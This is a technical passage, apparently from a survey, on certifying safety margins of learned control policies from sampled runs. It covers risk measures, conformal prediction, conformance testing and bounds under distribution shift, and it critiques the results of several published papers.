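Every proof in this section holds only for the supplied equations and disturbance set. In the competition, three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into a permitted range of angles within half a second and keeps it there until the end of the first second. They assumed that the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, can only model a network that reacts continuously, and under that assumption it found a run that misses the range. Both results are correct for their models, which differ in the timing of the network's updates but use the same network and pendulum.

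Zhang and Xu's sets are exact for the small network that imitates the carts, so the proof does not cover any difference between that network and real carts. A certified tolerance of 5 N is also limited to what was modelled. It covers every sequence of forces up to 5 N in the modelled direction, but not a force of 6 N, and it covers a late sensor reading or a heavier load only if the model includes them.

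## What margin can be established from sampled runs?

Proofs need the machine's equations and usually the network's weights. A team that has neither can still run the policy many times, in a simulator or on the real machine, and score every run. *CORE-RL* explains that this situation is common because vendors protect their intellectual property by delivering a policy as a sealed program, or as a remote service that receives a state and returns an action. The paper's example is the mobile phone network, where operators combine equipment from several vendors, and learned policies may soon tilt antennas and set transmission power. Nobody outside the vendor could compute reachable sets for such a policy.

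The team chooses a distribution of starting states and disturbances and draws N independent runs from it. The conclusions it can draw from these runs are probabilistic and apply to further runs from the same distribution.

### Counting failures

Suppose all N runs satisfy the formula. If the true failure probability were ε or more, the chance of this would be at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, so the team can state with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ that the failure probability is below ε. For a thousand runs with no failures, the upper bound is 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 0.46% at 99%.

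If some runs fail, *CORE-RL* uses the Clopper–Pearson bound. For k failures in N runs, this is the failure probability at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures equals a small chosen value δ. Five failures in 1,000 runs give a limit of about 1.05% at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). The normal approximation is unsafe here because zero failures would give an interval of zero width, as if the policy could never fail.

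*CORE-RL* repeats this test on a grid of sensor and action noise levels, and accepts the policy at a given level only if the upper limit on its failure rate is low enough. The resulting region of acceptable noise is closer to a disturbance tolerance than any robustness score because it has the units of the disturbance. However, it covers random noise rather than the worst sequence of errors of the same size. The bound at each grid point can also be wrong. With 25 points at 90% confidence each, up to 2.5 of the bounds will be wrong on average, so relying on the whole region requires higher confidence at each point.

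### The lowest score

A count of failures does not measure margins, but the same argument works for robustness scores. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, at least a fraction 1 − ε of all runs score no lower than the lowest of N sampled runs.

In an early application, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications* (Krasowski, Akella and colleagues, 2022) trained a mobile robot with proximal policy optimisation. The robot had to turn in a prescribed direction whenever a collision with a moving obstacle was near. A run scored −1 if it broke this rule, and otherwise scored higher the closer it ended to the goal and the sooner it got there. The lowest score in 50 runs was 0.221, so with 92.3% confidence, at least 95% of runs should score at least that much. A positive score means that the robot obeyed the rule, but the size of the score measures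 task performance, not a distance.

Krasowski and colleagues also used the method to look for a tolerance. The learner was only allowed to make small corrections to a safe controller's commands, so they first added random corrections to these commands and widened the range until the test failed. The widest range that passed was ±0.002 m/s in speed and ±0.01 rad/s in turning rate. After training, the learner mostly chose corrections near the edge of the range, where random corrections rarely stay for long. The first test did not cover this behavior, so they ran the test again on the trained policy.

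A more recent system, *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025), lets a regulator score runs of a sealed policy with STL. It reports the sum of the robustness values, the lowest value and the average over the runs that violate the rule. In one experiment, a policy trained with proximal policy optimisation drove 100 runs in a racing game. The formula above gives 95% confidence that at least 97% of further runs would score no lower than the lowest of these 100. However, the track and conditions were the same in every run and only the policy's own random choices varied, so this limit would contain no information about disturbances.

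The designers then changed the reward based on the scores and retrained. Across six specifications in the game and a robot navigation task, the satisfaction rate rose by 43.8% on average. The sum of the scores improved for all six specifications, but the lowest score and the average violation improved for only three, a difference that the sum alone does not show.

### Robustness risk

The lowest score depends on a single run, and the average can hide failures. Risk measures, which come from finance, describe the bad end of a distribution with less dependence on one run. Lindemann, Matni and Pappas (2022), in *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes*, applied them to STL by treating negative robustness as a cost. Lindemann and colleagues then extended the idea to continuous time. If Z = −ρ is the cost of a random run, its robustness risk is R(Z), where R is a risk measure.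 Two common choices are:

- Value-at-risk, VaR_β(Z), is the smallest number that the cost stays at or below with probability at least β.
- Conditional value-at-risk, CVaR_β(Z), is the average cost of the worst 1 − β share of runs. (This is exact for continuous distributions, and the general definition extends it to others.)

Suppose the corridor robot has ten equally likely runs, with robustness values of 0.30, 0.28, 0.25, 0.25, 0.22, 0.20, 0.18, 0.15, 0.05 and −0.10 m. Risk is measured on the negative of robustness, so a negative risk is a margin and a positive risk is a shortfall. At β = 0.8, the value-at-risk is −0.15 m, because eight of the ten runs have a robustness of at least 0.15 m. The conditional value-at-risk is 0.025 m, the average of −0.05 and 0.10 m from the two worst runs. The robot therefore has a margin of at least 0.15 m in 80% of runs, but an average shortfall of 0.025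 m in the worst 20%. If the worst run had a robustness of −10 m instead of −0.10 m, the value-at-risk would be the same, but the conditional value-at-risk would be almost 5 m.

Ideally, R would apply to the robustness degree. Since the degree is hard to compute, Lindemann and colleagues use the recursive robustness value and prove that

R(−degree) ≤ R(−ρ)

for every monotone risk measure, meaning one that never decreases when the cost of every outcome rises or stays the same. The value never exceeds the degree, so −ρ is at least as high as −degree in every run. The approximation can therefore make a policy look riskier than it is, but never safer.

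This result depends on the definition of degree. Here it is the distance to the nearest violating run, which is zero for runs that already violate the formula. With the signed degree of Fainekos and Pappas, a violating run can have a value of −0.1 and a degree of −0.5, so the value understates the violation. Margins hold under either definition, because if 85% of runs have a value of at least 0.2, the same runs have a degree of at least 0.2. But a mean or a conditional value-at-risk that includes violating runs can be too low if the degree is signed.

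### A bound from N runs

The true distribution of Z is unknown, so the team has to estimate the value-at-risk from its sample and allow for bad luck. Let F̂(α) be the share of the N runs whose cost is at most α. The upper bound of Lindemann and colleagues is the smallest α for which

F̂(α) − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N) ≥ β

If Z has a continuous distribution, the true value-at-risk is at or below this α with probability at least 1 − δ.

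With 1,000 runs and δ = 0.01, the correction adds 0.0515 to β. For β = 0.85, the bound is therefore the lowest cost that at least 90.15% of the runs stay within. This is the 902nd lowest cost, compared with the 850th for an uncorrected estimate. For β = 0.95, the bound would require 100.15% of the runs, so it is infinite until there are about 1,060 runs. The paper's bounds for β = 0.85 and β = 0.9 follow from its formula, but the finite bounds it reports for β = 0.95 from 1,000 runs do not.

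The correction is large partly because it covers every level β at once. If the team chooses one level in advance, the lowest-score rule requires far fewer runs. With 90 runs, the lowest score is a valid lower limit for 95% of runs at 99% confidence.

Bounds on the conditional value-at-risk are much looser. They require the robustness to lie between two known limits a and b, and the correction is √(5 ln(3/δ) / (N(1 − β))) · (b − a). For N = 1,000 runs, δ = 0.01, β = 0.85 and b − a = 3.5 m, the correction is 1.53 m.

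### Four controllers on a double left turn

In 2022, Lindemann and colleagues applied these bounds to four neural networks that steer a car in the driving simulator CARLA. Two had learned to imitate an expert controller, and two were based on barrier functions learned from expert driving. One network of each kind received the full state of the car, while the other received less information. For example, one of the barrier-function networks had to estimate the car's position from camera images. None of the four was trained by reinforcement learning, but the statistical method uses only the sampled runs, so it would be the same for a policy that was.

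Each network drove 1,000 runs through a double left turn at 20 km/h. The car started up to 1 m from the intended path and up to 0.4 radians off its direction, and random noise of up to 0.1 radians disturbed the steering. The rule required the cross-track error, the car's distance from the path, to stay within 2.25 m at all times. The table gives upper bounds on the cost in metres at 99% confidence. Lower numbers are better, and negative numbers are safety margins.

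| Controller | Mean cost | Value-at-risk, β = 0.85 | Runs that satisfy the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, full state | −0.248 | −0.168 | 97.5% |
| Barrier, full state | −0.375 | 0.135 | 86.3% |
| Imitation, partial state | 1.166 | 1.25 | 0.5% |
| Barrier, camera | 0.357 | 0.58 | 36.4% |

Among the full-state controllers, the barrier controller has the better mean robustness and the imitation controller has the better value-at-risk. The barrier controller usually keeps the car closer to the path but breaks the rule in about one run in seven. Lindemann and colleagues prefer the imitation controller for this rule, which seems right if leaving the band means hitting something.

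The evidence is stronger for the ranking by value-at-risk than for the ranking by mean cost. The mean cost lies between −0.610 and −0.248 for the imitation controller and between −0.736 and −0.375 for the barrier controller. These intervals overlap, so the bounds alone do not settle which mean is better. The value-at-risk intervals, −0.258 to −0.168 for the imitation controller and −0.125 to 0.135 for the barrier controller, do not overlap. The bounds on the conditional value-at-risk, 1.436 and 1.818, are useless because the researchers had capped the cost of a run at 1.25.

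The next table compares the two full-state controllers on other rules about the same error. It again shows the bound on the 0.85 value-at-risk, with the satisfaction rate in brackets.

| Rule for the cross-track error | Imitation | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| always within 2.25 m | −0.168 (97.5%) | 0.135 (86.3%) |
| within 2.25 m from second 10 onwards | −0.168 (97.5%) | −0.944 (100%) |
| falls within 1.25 m by second 5 and stays there for 5 s | −0.584 (100%) | −0.157 (99.8%) |
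| from second 10, any error above 1.25 m is corrected within 5 s, for 5 s | 0.088 (70.3%) | −0.015 (97.4%) |

If the first 10 seconds are excluded, the barrier controller is clearly better, with a margin of 0.944 m compared with 0.168 m. All 137 of its failures happened in those 10 seconds, while the car was recovering from its off-centre start. The researchers chose how far off-centre the car could start, and a team whose cars always join the lane near the middle might reasonably choose the barrier controller. A claim that one controller has the larger margin is therefore incomplete without the statistic, the time window and the starting conditions. These figures don't show how much steering noise beyond 0.1 radians either car could take.

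### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction reaches a similar bound by a simpler argument. Take k calibration runs and one future run, all independent and from the same distribution. The future run is equally likely to have any rank among the k + 1 costs. So if the team sorts the k costs from lowest to highest and takes

C = the p-th lowest cost, with p = (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up,

the future run's cost is at most C with probability at least 1 − δ. Its robustness is then at least −C. With 99 runs and δ = 0.05, p is 95, so the fifth-lowest robustness in the sample is a 95% lower bound for the next run.

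This 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn, and the true figure for the set it did draw may be lower. With 99 runs, about 44% of calibration sets give a bound that covers less than 95% of future runs. The team would have to use the second-lowest score instead of the fifth-lowest to be 95% confident that its bound covers at least 95% of future runs.

The table shows the smallest sample that gives any finite bound for 95% of runs.

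| Method | Runs | Meaning of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | 19 | the next run is above it with 95% probability, averaged over calibration sets |
| Lowest score | 90 | 95% of runs are above it, with 99% confidence |
| Value-at-risk formula | 1,060 | the same, and valid for all levels β at once |

### A bound while the machine is running

The methods so far evaluate a policy before use. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to estimate the robustness of a run that is still in progress. A recurrent network predicts the rest of the run from its observed part, and evaluating the STL formula on the result gives a predicted robustness. Because this prediction can be too high, the method calculates the error, predicted minus actual robustness, on the calibration runs and computes C from these errors.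 If the predicted robustness is 0.5 m and C is 0.2 m, the robustness of the current run is at least 0.3 m with the chosen probability.

An indirect version bounds the prediction error at every future step and then evaluates the formula on the worst states within these bounds. It can show which part of the formula is at risk of being violated, but it has to divide δ among the steps. For δ = 0.05 and 200 steps, each step gets 0.00025, and the bound is infinite with fewer than 3,999 calibration runs.

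They tested both versions on a simulated F-16 that was flown by a conventional controller and had to stay above 750 m for the next two seconds. With 5,680 calibration runs, the direct bound held in 96 of 100 test runs, close to the intended 95. The indirect version gave lower estimates. They had only 200 calibration runs each for the imitation and barrier controllers in CARLA, so they used the direct version there. For the rule about staying within 2.25 m, its bound held in 95 of 100 runs for each controller.

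The guarantee covers all runs taken together, so it does not give the chance of failure in the present situation, which a driver or safety system would want to know. If 3% of runs include a skid and the prediction is so optimistic that the bound fails in all of them, the bound can still hold in the other 97%. The guarantee also applies only to one moment chosen in advance, so recalculating the bound throughout a run creates many chances for it to be wrong.

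### A conformal filter on a learned policy

One of the two throttle filters in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* puts such a monitor inside the control loop of the simulated F-16. At each step, a simple linear model predicts the next airspeed for each reachable throttle setting, and conformal prediction supplies an error interval. The filter repeats the prediction to cover the next six steps (0.6 seconds). It then applies the most permissive throttle setting whose worst-case robustness is positive, or the setting with the highest worst-case robustness if none is positive.

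Under the strongest disturbances, the policy succeeded in 19 of 20 runs with this filter, compared with 12 without any filter. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about one time in fifty, so the filter probably helped. But with only 20 runs, the most we can say at 95% confidence is that the true success rate is at least 78%. The filter also made the aircraft slower to respond. In undisturbed flight, the aircraft took 6.3 seconds to settle after a change in the target speed, compared with 2.3 seconds under the policy alone.

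The conformal intervals do not support the paper's claim of a strong probabilistic guarantee. The researchers set δ = 0.30, so each interval is meant to contain the next airspeed only 70% of the time. Over six predictions in a row, the 30% chances of failure add up to more than 100%, so no probability above zero is guaranteed for all six holding. The researchers also calibrated the model on undisturbed flights, whereas the 19 successes came from disturbed ones. Methods exist that widen the intervals to allow for limited changes of this kind. The success rate is therefore a test result for one set of disturbances, and it would be the same if the filter used intervals of the same width from any other source.

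### Keeping a certificate while the policy changes

A sample describes only the policy that produced it, so every round of training makes the certificate obsolete. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, try to carry a certificate over from a safe base policy to a faster one. They require that the new policy never chooses an action with more than α times the probability density it has under the base policy. Any given run of T steps can then become at most αᵀ times as likely, and so can the set of all failing runs:

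failure probability of the new policy ≤ αᵀ × the bound for the base policy

This was tested on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without entering a hazard. About 10,000 runs of the base policy gave a bound of 0.009 with 99.99999% confidence. With at most 21 steps per run, a factor of α = 1.12 raises the bound to about 0.1, but the robot reached its goal 2.1% sooner. At α = 1.25, the bound reaches 1 and is useless.

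The policies were much safer in testing than the advance guarantee implied. In 1,000 test runs at each setting, the bound computed from the observed failures stayed near 0.025 from α = 1 to 1.25. For a policy trained under the constraint, it was still near 0.025 at α = 100. The advance guarantee is so loose because its exponent is the number of steps in a run, T. For a run of 600 steps, such as one minute at ten commands a second, accepting a tenfold increase in the bound would still limit α to 1.004. Cloete and colleagues kept T small by reducing the control frequency tenfold, which many machines could not tolerate. For most policies, it is probably better to train without the constraint and sample again afterwards.

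Sampled runs can also guide training. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, label whole runs as safe or unsafe and fit two barrier functions to the states the runs visited. One barrier function allows a lower rate of violations than the other and encloses a smaller region. The sample leaves the most doubt about states between the two boundaries, so the next phase of training starts there. They report that this tightens the bounds much more than adding random disturbances to training. Their guarantee assumes that training and deployment runs have the same distribution.

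### Rare failures and missing disturbances

Sampled runs provide only weak evidence of a policy's safety under rare conditions or distribution shift, both of which *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) lists among the causes of unsafe behaviour in learned policies.

If a policy fails once in 100,000 runs on average, a test of 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of missing the failure. To show at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, a team needs about 300,000 runs without a failure. At one minute each, that is 208 days of driving. Large-scale simulation can produce that many runs for a simple machine, but the driving simulator CARLA runs in real time.

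When robustness declines gradually, it can give an earlier warning, because a policy that sometimes fails should more often come close to failing. But the black-box lane-keeping policy scores 0.9 or more as long as the robot stays within 0.1 of the centre, and once the robot gets further out it soon leaves the lane. A thousand scores above 0.9 would look very reassuring without ruling out this failure. Falsification is more likely to find it, but the team cannot add the runs from the search to its sample, because they do not come from the chosen distribution.

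A sample also does not describe disturbances that the distribution leaves out or makes extremely unlikely. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) notes that guarantees from sampled runs limit the violation rate over a distribution and need not account for the worst case. For example, the lane-keeping policy u = −0.05x would very probably pass a thousand short runs with independent random pushes of up to 0.1, but a steady push of 0.1 takes the robot out of its lane at step 14.

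## What remains of the margin when the disturbance model is wrong?

A policy that learned in a simulator almost always meets different conditions on a real machine. The wind may be steadier than the simulated gusts, a sensor may drop readings, or commands may arrive late. A bound from sampled runs or from a proof then no longer applies as it stands, but the team may be able to derive a weaker one in one of three ways:

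- It can limit how far a run drifts when the conditions change, and add that distance to the risk.
- It can measure how far apart the runs of two systems are, and transfer the specification with a smaller margin.
- It can assume a limit on the statistical distance between the old and new distributions of runs, and choose a stricter bound.

All three require some knowledge of the new conditions.

### The risk verification gap

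Cleaveland and colleagues compare a nominal system, on which the policy trained, with a perturbed one, such as a more detailed simulator or the real machine. Suppose a perturbed run never strays more than Δ from the nominal run with the same random events. With signed-distance predicates, no robustness score then falls by more than Δ. For a risk measure R such as the value-at-risk, it follows that

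R(−ρ of perturbed runs) ≤ R(−ρ of nominal runs) + Δ

The risk verification gap, which is the increase in risk from the nominal to the perturbed system, is at most Δ. Suppose the corridor robot has a margin of at least 0.15 m in 80% of simulated runs, and the real robot always stays within 0.05 m of the simulated one. The real robot then has a margin of at least 0.10 m in 80% of runs. For two policies, if one's nominal risk is at least 2Δ lower than the other's, its perturbed risk is no higher than the other's.

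The difficulty is finding Δ. One option is to combine the Lipschitz constants of the machine, the sensors and the network into a single growth factor L, which gives

Δ(t+1) = L · Δ(t) + D, starting from Δ(0) = 0

where D covers the difference between the old and new disturbances at each step. For the lane-keeping policy u = −0.5x, the separate constants again give L = 1.5. If the pushes lie between −0.1 and 0.1 in both systems but follow different patterns, D is 0.2. The bound is then 0.2, 0.5, 0.95 and 1.63 after the first four steps and almost 23 after ten, although the lane extends only 1 to either side. Like the earlier Lipschitz bounds, it loosens with time because it assumes that the loop always amplifies differences.

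This policy halves the difference between two runs at each step, so they can never be more than 0.2 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4 apart, however long they last. Every incrementally stable loop has a fixed limit like this.

Cleaveland and colleagues also treat the distance between runs as random and add its risk instead of its maximum, so that rare large differences count for less. This gives a guarantee only if the risk of a sum never exceeds the sum of the risks, which is true of the conditional value-at-risk but not of the value-at-risk. With the value-at-risk, the result is only an estimate. For example, suppose 4% of nominal runs have a cost of 1 and the others 0, and the perturbation adds a cost of 1 in a different 4%. At β = 0.95, the value-at-risk of each part is 0, but that of the sum is 1 because 8% of runs now have a cost of 1.

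### An underwater vehicle and a racing car

In 2022, Cleaveland and colleagues tested both versions on policies trained by reinforcement learning. The first machine was an underwater vehicle that uses sonar to inspect a pipeline on the seafloor. Whenever the vehicle left a set range of distances from the pipeline, it had to return within a time limit. The team trained the policies on a simplified, partly linear model because the detailed physics simulator was too slow.

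The policies differ in the range of distances counted as safe in the reward. The researchers ran each policy 5,000 times in the simple model and 300 times in the detailed simulator, for three minutes per run. The table gives the value-at-risk at β = 0.9, and negative values are margins.

| Policy (safety range) | Simple model | Detailed simulator | Bound from the largest distance between runs | Bound from the risk of that distance |
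|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10.1 | −7.9 | 10.4 | 5.2 |
| 15 | −1.9 | 5.1 | 39.4 | 28.1 |
| 30 | −8.3 | −6.0 | 20.5 | 7.3 |
| 50 | −10.1 | −8.4 | 14.9 | 5.7 |

Three of the four policies kept most of their margin, and the clearly riskiest policy in the simple model was also the riskiest in the detailed simulator. This is encouraging, but the theory does not explain it. The largest distances between runs were 20 or more, so the theory guarantees a policy's rank only if its lead is over 40, and the biggest lead was about 8.

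The bounds are all positive, so they could not have certified any of the policies. This is probably because the distance between runs counts harmless differences, such as one vehicle being further along the pipeline. The tails also changed more than the table suggests. For the policy with range 30, the conditional value-at-risk went from a margin of 5.3 in the simple model to a shortfall of 8.8.

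The second machine was an F1/10 car, a one-tenth-scale racing car that had to take a right-hand turn in a hallway without getting too close to the walls. Its six policies steered using 21 laser distance readings and were trained on a simulated sensor that always returned all 21. The researchers then tried two less ideal sensors. In one, five random readings were missing for the whole run. In the other, a generative network trained on data from the real car imitated the readings of that car's sensor. Each policy drove 50,000 runs with each sensor.

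| Policy | Ideal sensor | Five readings missing | Imitated real sensor | Bound for the imitated sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.091 | 0.111 | 0.122 | 2.02 |
| 2 | −0.059 | 0.084 | 0.085 | 1.83 |
| 3 | −0.037 | 0.165 | 0.119 | 1.57 |
| 4 | −0.091 | 0.026 | 0.106 | 1.59 |
| 5 | −0.067 | 0.041 | 0.080 | 0.94 |
| 6 | −0.050 | 0.030 | 0.055 | 0.81 |

All six policies had a margin with the ideal sensor but lost it with each of the other two sensors. Policy 1 went from the lowest risk with the ideal sensor to the highest with the imitated one, while policy 6 went from second highest to lowest. Nominal robustness therefore predicted poorly which policy would transfer. Testing with missing readings was more informative, particularly in the tail of the distribution. Policy 4 had the lowest value-at-risk in that test, but policies 5 and 6 had lower conditional value-at-risk and also did better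 with the imitated sensor.

The last column adds the risk of the distance between runs to the risk with missing readings. The bounds are 11 to 22 times as large as the measured risks, though Cleaveland and colleagues call them "a bit larger".

The researchers fed the policies laser data recorded from the real car and compared the steering commands, but no policy drove the physical car in these tests. The imitated sensor produced commands much closer to those from real data than the ideal sensor did, although one policy still behaved quite differently. The method also needs pairs of runs with the same random events, which two simulators can provide but a real machine usually cannot. Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who has runs of the perturbed system could compute its risk directly.

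### Conformance

Conformance testing checks whether two systems behave similarly enough for results about one to apply to the other. In *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, Xin Qin and colleagues call two systems (ε, δ)-conformant if their runs are at most ε apart with probability at least 1 − δ. They prove that if the first system has robustness at least c with probability 1 − δ′, the second has robustness at least c − ε with probability 1 − δ − δ′.

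Suppose the simulated corridor robot has a margin of at least 0.2 m in 95% of runs, and the real robot stays within 0.05 m of the simulated one in 95% of runs. Each condition fails in 5% of runs, so at least one fails in at most 10%, and the real robot has a margin of at least 0.15 m in at least 90% of runs. This argument adds failure probabilities, so it does not require value-at-risk to be subadditive, which it is not in general.

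The proof also works for any pairing of real and simulated runs, so a team does not have to recreate the same gust of wind, although careless pairing makes ε larger.

In 2023, Qin and colleagues tested the transfer on four pairs of simulated systems, changing only the controller within each pair. They also proved a version for risk measures, which adds the risk of the distance to the risk of the first system. The table uses this version with conditional value-at-risk as the risk measure.

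| System | Risk of first version | Risk of distance between runs | Guaranteed limit for second version | Measured risk of second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car model | −0.27 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | −62.3 | 200.3 | 138.0 | −62.3 |
| Learned steering in CARLA | −0.31 | 2.04 | 1.73 | 0.88 |
| Spacecraft docking | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Every limit held, but none guaranteed a margin. The two versions of the F-16 had exactly the same margin, yet the transferred result allows a shortfall of 138 feet, presumably because their runs differed most when the aircraft was far above the minimum altitude. The CARLA pair is the imitation and barrier controllers from the earlier lane-keeping experiment. The distance between them is about 2 m, almost all of the permitted 2.25 m, so the second controller would have had very little guaranteed margin even if the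 first had stayed perfectly centred.

Qin and colleagues also define a stricter kind of conformance for inputs that might be chosen maliciously, where the runs must stay close for all inputs at once. For the simple car model, they divided the starting positions into 25 cells, sampled 650 runs from each and obtained a bound of 0.82, which held in at least 99.9% of new runs. But they prove only that the bound holds with the stated probability for each input separately. If it fails in 5% of cases for each input, and those cases differ between inputs, it may fail for at least one input in far more than 5% of cases.

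An older definition, from *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Zarei and colleagues, 2021), compares outcomes instead of runs. It requires two systems to satisfy each formula in a family with nearly the same probability, for example "settles within t seconds" for every t. In their experiments, small neural lane-keeping controllers could fail this test against the conventional controller they were meant to replace, while larger networks passed. A simplified version of Toyota's engine model also failed against the full model. Qin and colleagues object that two systems can have equal success rates and behave completely differently. That matters if the team wants to reuse results for other requirements, but not if it only needs the failure rate for this one.

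In *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (November 2026), Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff enlarge a model's disturbance sets just enough for the model to reproduce every measured run, rather than measuring how far the model is from the machine. Finding these sets is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. A proof about the enlarged model then also covers the measured behaviour.

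How much carries over depends on what "reproduce" means. The weaker condition, that each measured value lie in the model's reachable set at that step, is enough to transfer a proof that the machine never enters a forbidden region. But reachable sets don't record which values can follow one another. In one of their examples, a single disturbance shifts a pendulum's reading to either a or −a, where it stays for the next step. Both values are reachable at both steps, so the sets also allow a jump from a to −a that cannot happen. For requirements that link several moments, the model must be able to reproduce each measured run as a whole.

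Lützow and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems and on measurements from a real industrial robot. Their models covered new runs more reliably than models from simpler methods, with sets of similar or smaller size. They also proved bounds on the probability that a new run falls outside the model, provided it comes from the same distribution as the measured runs.

### Robust conformal prediction

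Ordinary conformal prediction assumes that calibration runs and future runs come from the same distribution. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) relaxes this assumption for a monitor that predicts the robustness of a run in progress. It assumes only that the statistical distance between the distributions of calibration and future runs is at most ε.

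The simplest such distance is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If this distance is 0.1, a violation can be up to 10 percentage points more likely in deployment than in testing.

Suppose the team has 2,000 calibration runs and accepts a probability of δ = 0.2 that the bound fails. Without a shift, the team sorts the prediction errors and takes the 1,601st smallest, because 2,001 × 0.8 = 1,600.8. With a shift of up to ε = 0.1, errors above the bound may be 10 percentage points more common in deployment, so the bound has to cover 90% of the calibration distribution instead of 80%. The team then takes the 1,801st smallest error, because 2,001 × 0.9 = 1,800.9.

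At ε = 0.2, a fifth of deployment runs may be unlike anything in the calibration data and have errors of any size. Even a bound that covers the whole calibration distribution could miss these runs, so the bound becomes infinite. The same happens whenever ε is at least δ, however many calibration runs there are. A 99% guarantee therefore requires knowing that the total variation distance is below 0.01.

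Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a Franka robot arm in Nvidia's simulator Isaac Sim. A conventional controller had to pick up a box, show it to a human inspector and put it down at a target, moving it slowly whenever it was near the inspector. In the calibration runs, the box started at a random point in a 20 cm by 20 cm square. For the test runs, they shifted the square 1 cm along each axis. A recurrent network predicted the rest of each run from its first 400 steps.

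With an estimated ε of 0.051, the robust bound was larger than the ordinary one, which failed under the shift. Two other versions of the method compute separate bounds for parts of the formula so that an operator can see what is going wrong. With ε = 0.076, their bounds held in more than the intended 80% of test runs.

This small shift also shows a weakness of total variation. The two squares overlap by about 90%, so the distance between the distributions of starting points alone is almost 0.1. With a shift of 2.2 cm, that distance would be 0.21, and a bound based on the distance between whole runs would be infinite at δ = 0.2, even if the arm could easily handle the difference. Zhao and colleagues reduced the problem by estimating the distance between the distributions of prediction errors, which cannot exceed the distance between the distributions of runs.

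Qin and colleagues use a more extreme example to argue against measuring conformance with statistical divergences. If one system always stays at 0 and the other always stays at 0.01, one common divergence between them is infinite, and total variation is at its maximum of 1. If conformance were measured by the distance between runs instead, the margin would shrink by only 0.01. Total variation is more useful for rare, drastic changes. If the only change is that 3% of real runs include a skid, the total variation ε is at most 0.03, however far the machine skids from its intended path.

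### Where the numbers come from

Δ and ε describe conditions that the team has usually not yet seen. Zhao and colleagues estimated ε from 800 runs of the shifted system to check their theory, and they say that in practice ε can serve as a tuning parameter. A team with 800 deployment runs would hardly need the robust method, because it could use them to calibrate ordinary conformal prediction, which needs only four runs for a finite bound at δ = 0.2. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, extend the method to simulated drone swarms in which one drone stops cooperating. They too say that ε is often not known exactly in advance.

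A distance measured under one set of conditions may also be wrong under another, because the policy can react to new conditions in ways earlier runs did not reveal. For example, if the black-box lane-keeping policy were run in a thousand pairs of simulated and real runs with pushes of up to 0.05, the two runs in a pair would never be more than 0.2 apart, which would justify a small Δ. Yet a steady push of 0.06 would still take the real robot out of its lane. The F1/10 policies failed in a similar way, since their behaviour with complete readings did not show what they would do with five missing.

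Other agents can also react to the policy. If a delivery robot starts driving more assertively, pedestrians may keep out of its way or misjudge it, and either reaction changes the distribution of runs. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) enlarges the safety distance at every policy update by an amount meant to cover the change in other agents' behaviour. The method still has to be given a limit on how strongly those agents react.

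### Estimating the shift during operation

Complete deployment runs are scarce at first, but a machine can often observe something simpler that indicates how conditions have changed, such as traffic density or visibility. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use such quantities with a generative model trained on runs from varied conditions. During operation, the machine observes the current density, generates artificial calibration runs for it and plans its path around the resulting prediction regions. Robust conformal prediction allows for errors in the generative model.

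They measure those errors with a distance that has two parts, one for how far every outcome may move and one for the share of outcomes that may change completely. A shift of a few centimetres adds a small amount to the bound instead of making it infinite. In a simulator of moving crowds, their method kept the intended level of safety under several shifts and caused fewer violations than a planner with fixed calibration data. The method still has to assume a limit on the remaining error, and it can only adapt to changes that show up in the observed quantity. If that quantity is traffic density, for example, the method cannot adapt to a worn brake.

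Calibration runs can also be weighted to match deployment conditions. If 10% of them took place on a wet floor but 30% of deployment runs do, each wet run should get a weight of 3 and each dry run about 0.78. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates such weights from a small amount of deployment data and uses them to learn STL formulas that describe observed behaviour. The same weighting could be applied to a policy's robustness scores. It assumes that scores under the same conditions have the same distribution in deployment as in calibration, and it cannot correct for conditions that are missing from the calibration data.

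Adaptive conformal prediction widens the bound after errors and narrows it after successes, so it doesn't need to estimate the shift. Rahaman and colleagues object that this only guarantees an average over time, which is a serious limitation for safety because a bound that fails 5% of the time over a year could fail throughout that year's storms.

### Choosing how much shift to allow for

If designers cannot estimate the shift, they can choose a set of possible distributions and require the bound to hold for all of them. This is a distributionally robust approach, and choosing the size of the set, ε, resembles choosing a safety factor in engineering.

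The calculation can also start from an acceptable violation rate and find how large a change in the distribution of runs the policy can tolerate. Suppose 2% of test runs violate the rule and the designer can accept 10%. Ignoring sampling error, the guarantee holds as long as the total variation distance between the distributions of runs in testing and in deployment is at most 0.08. This is a margin against a wrong disturbance model, but it is measured in probability. Converting it into newtons of wind force or kilograms of load would require knowing how wind and load change the distribution of runs.

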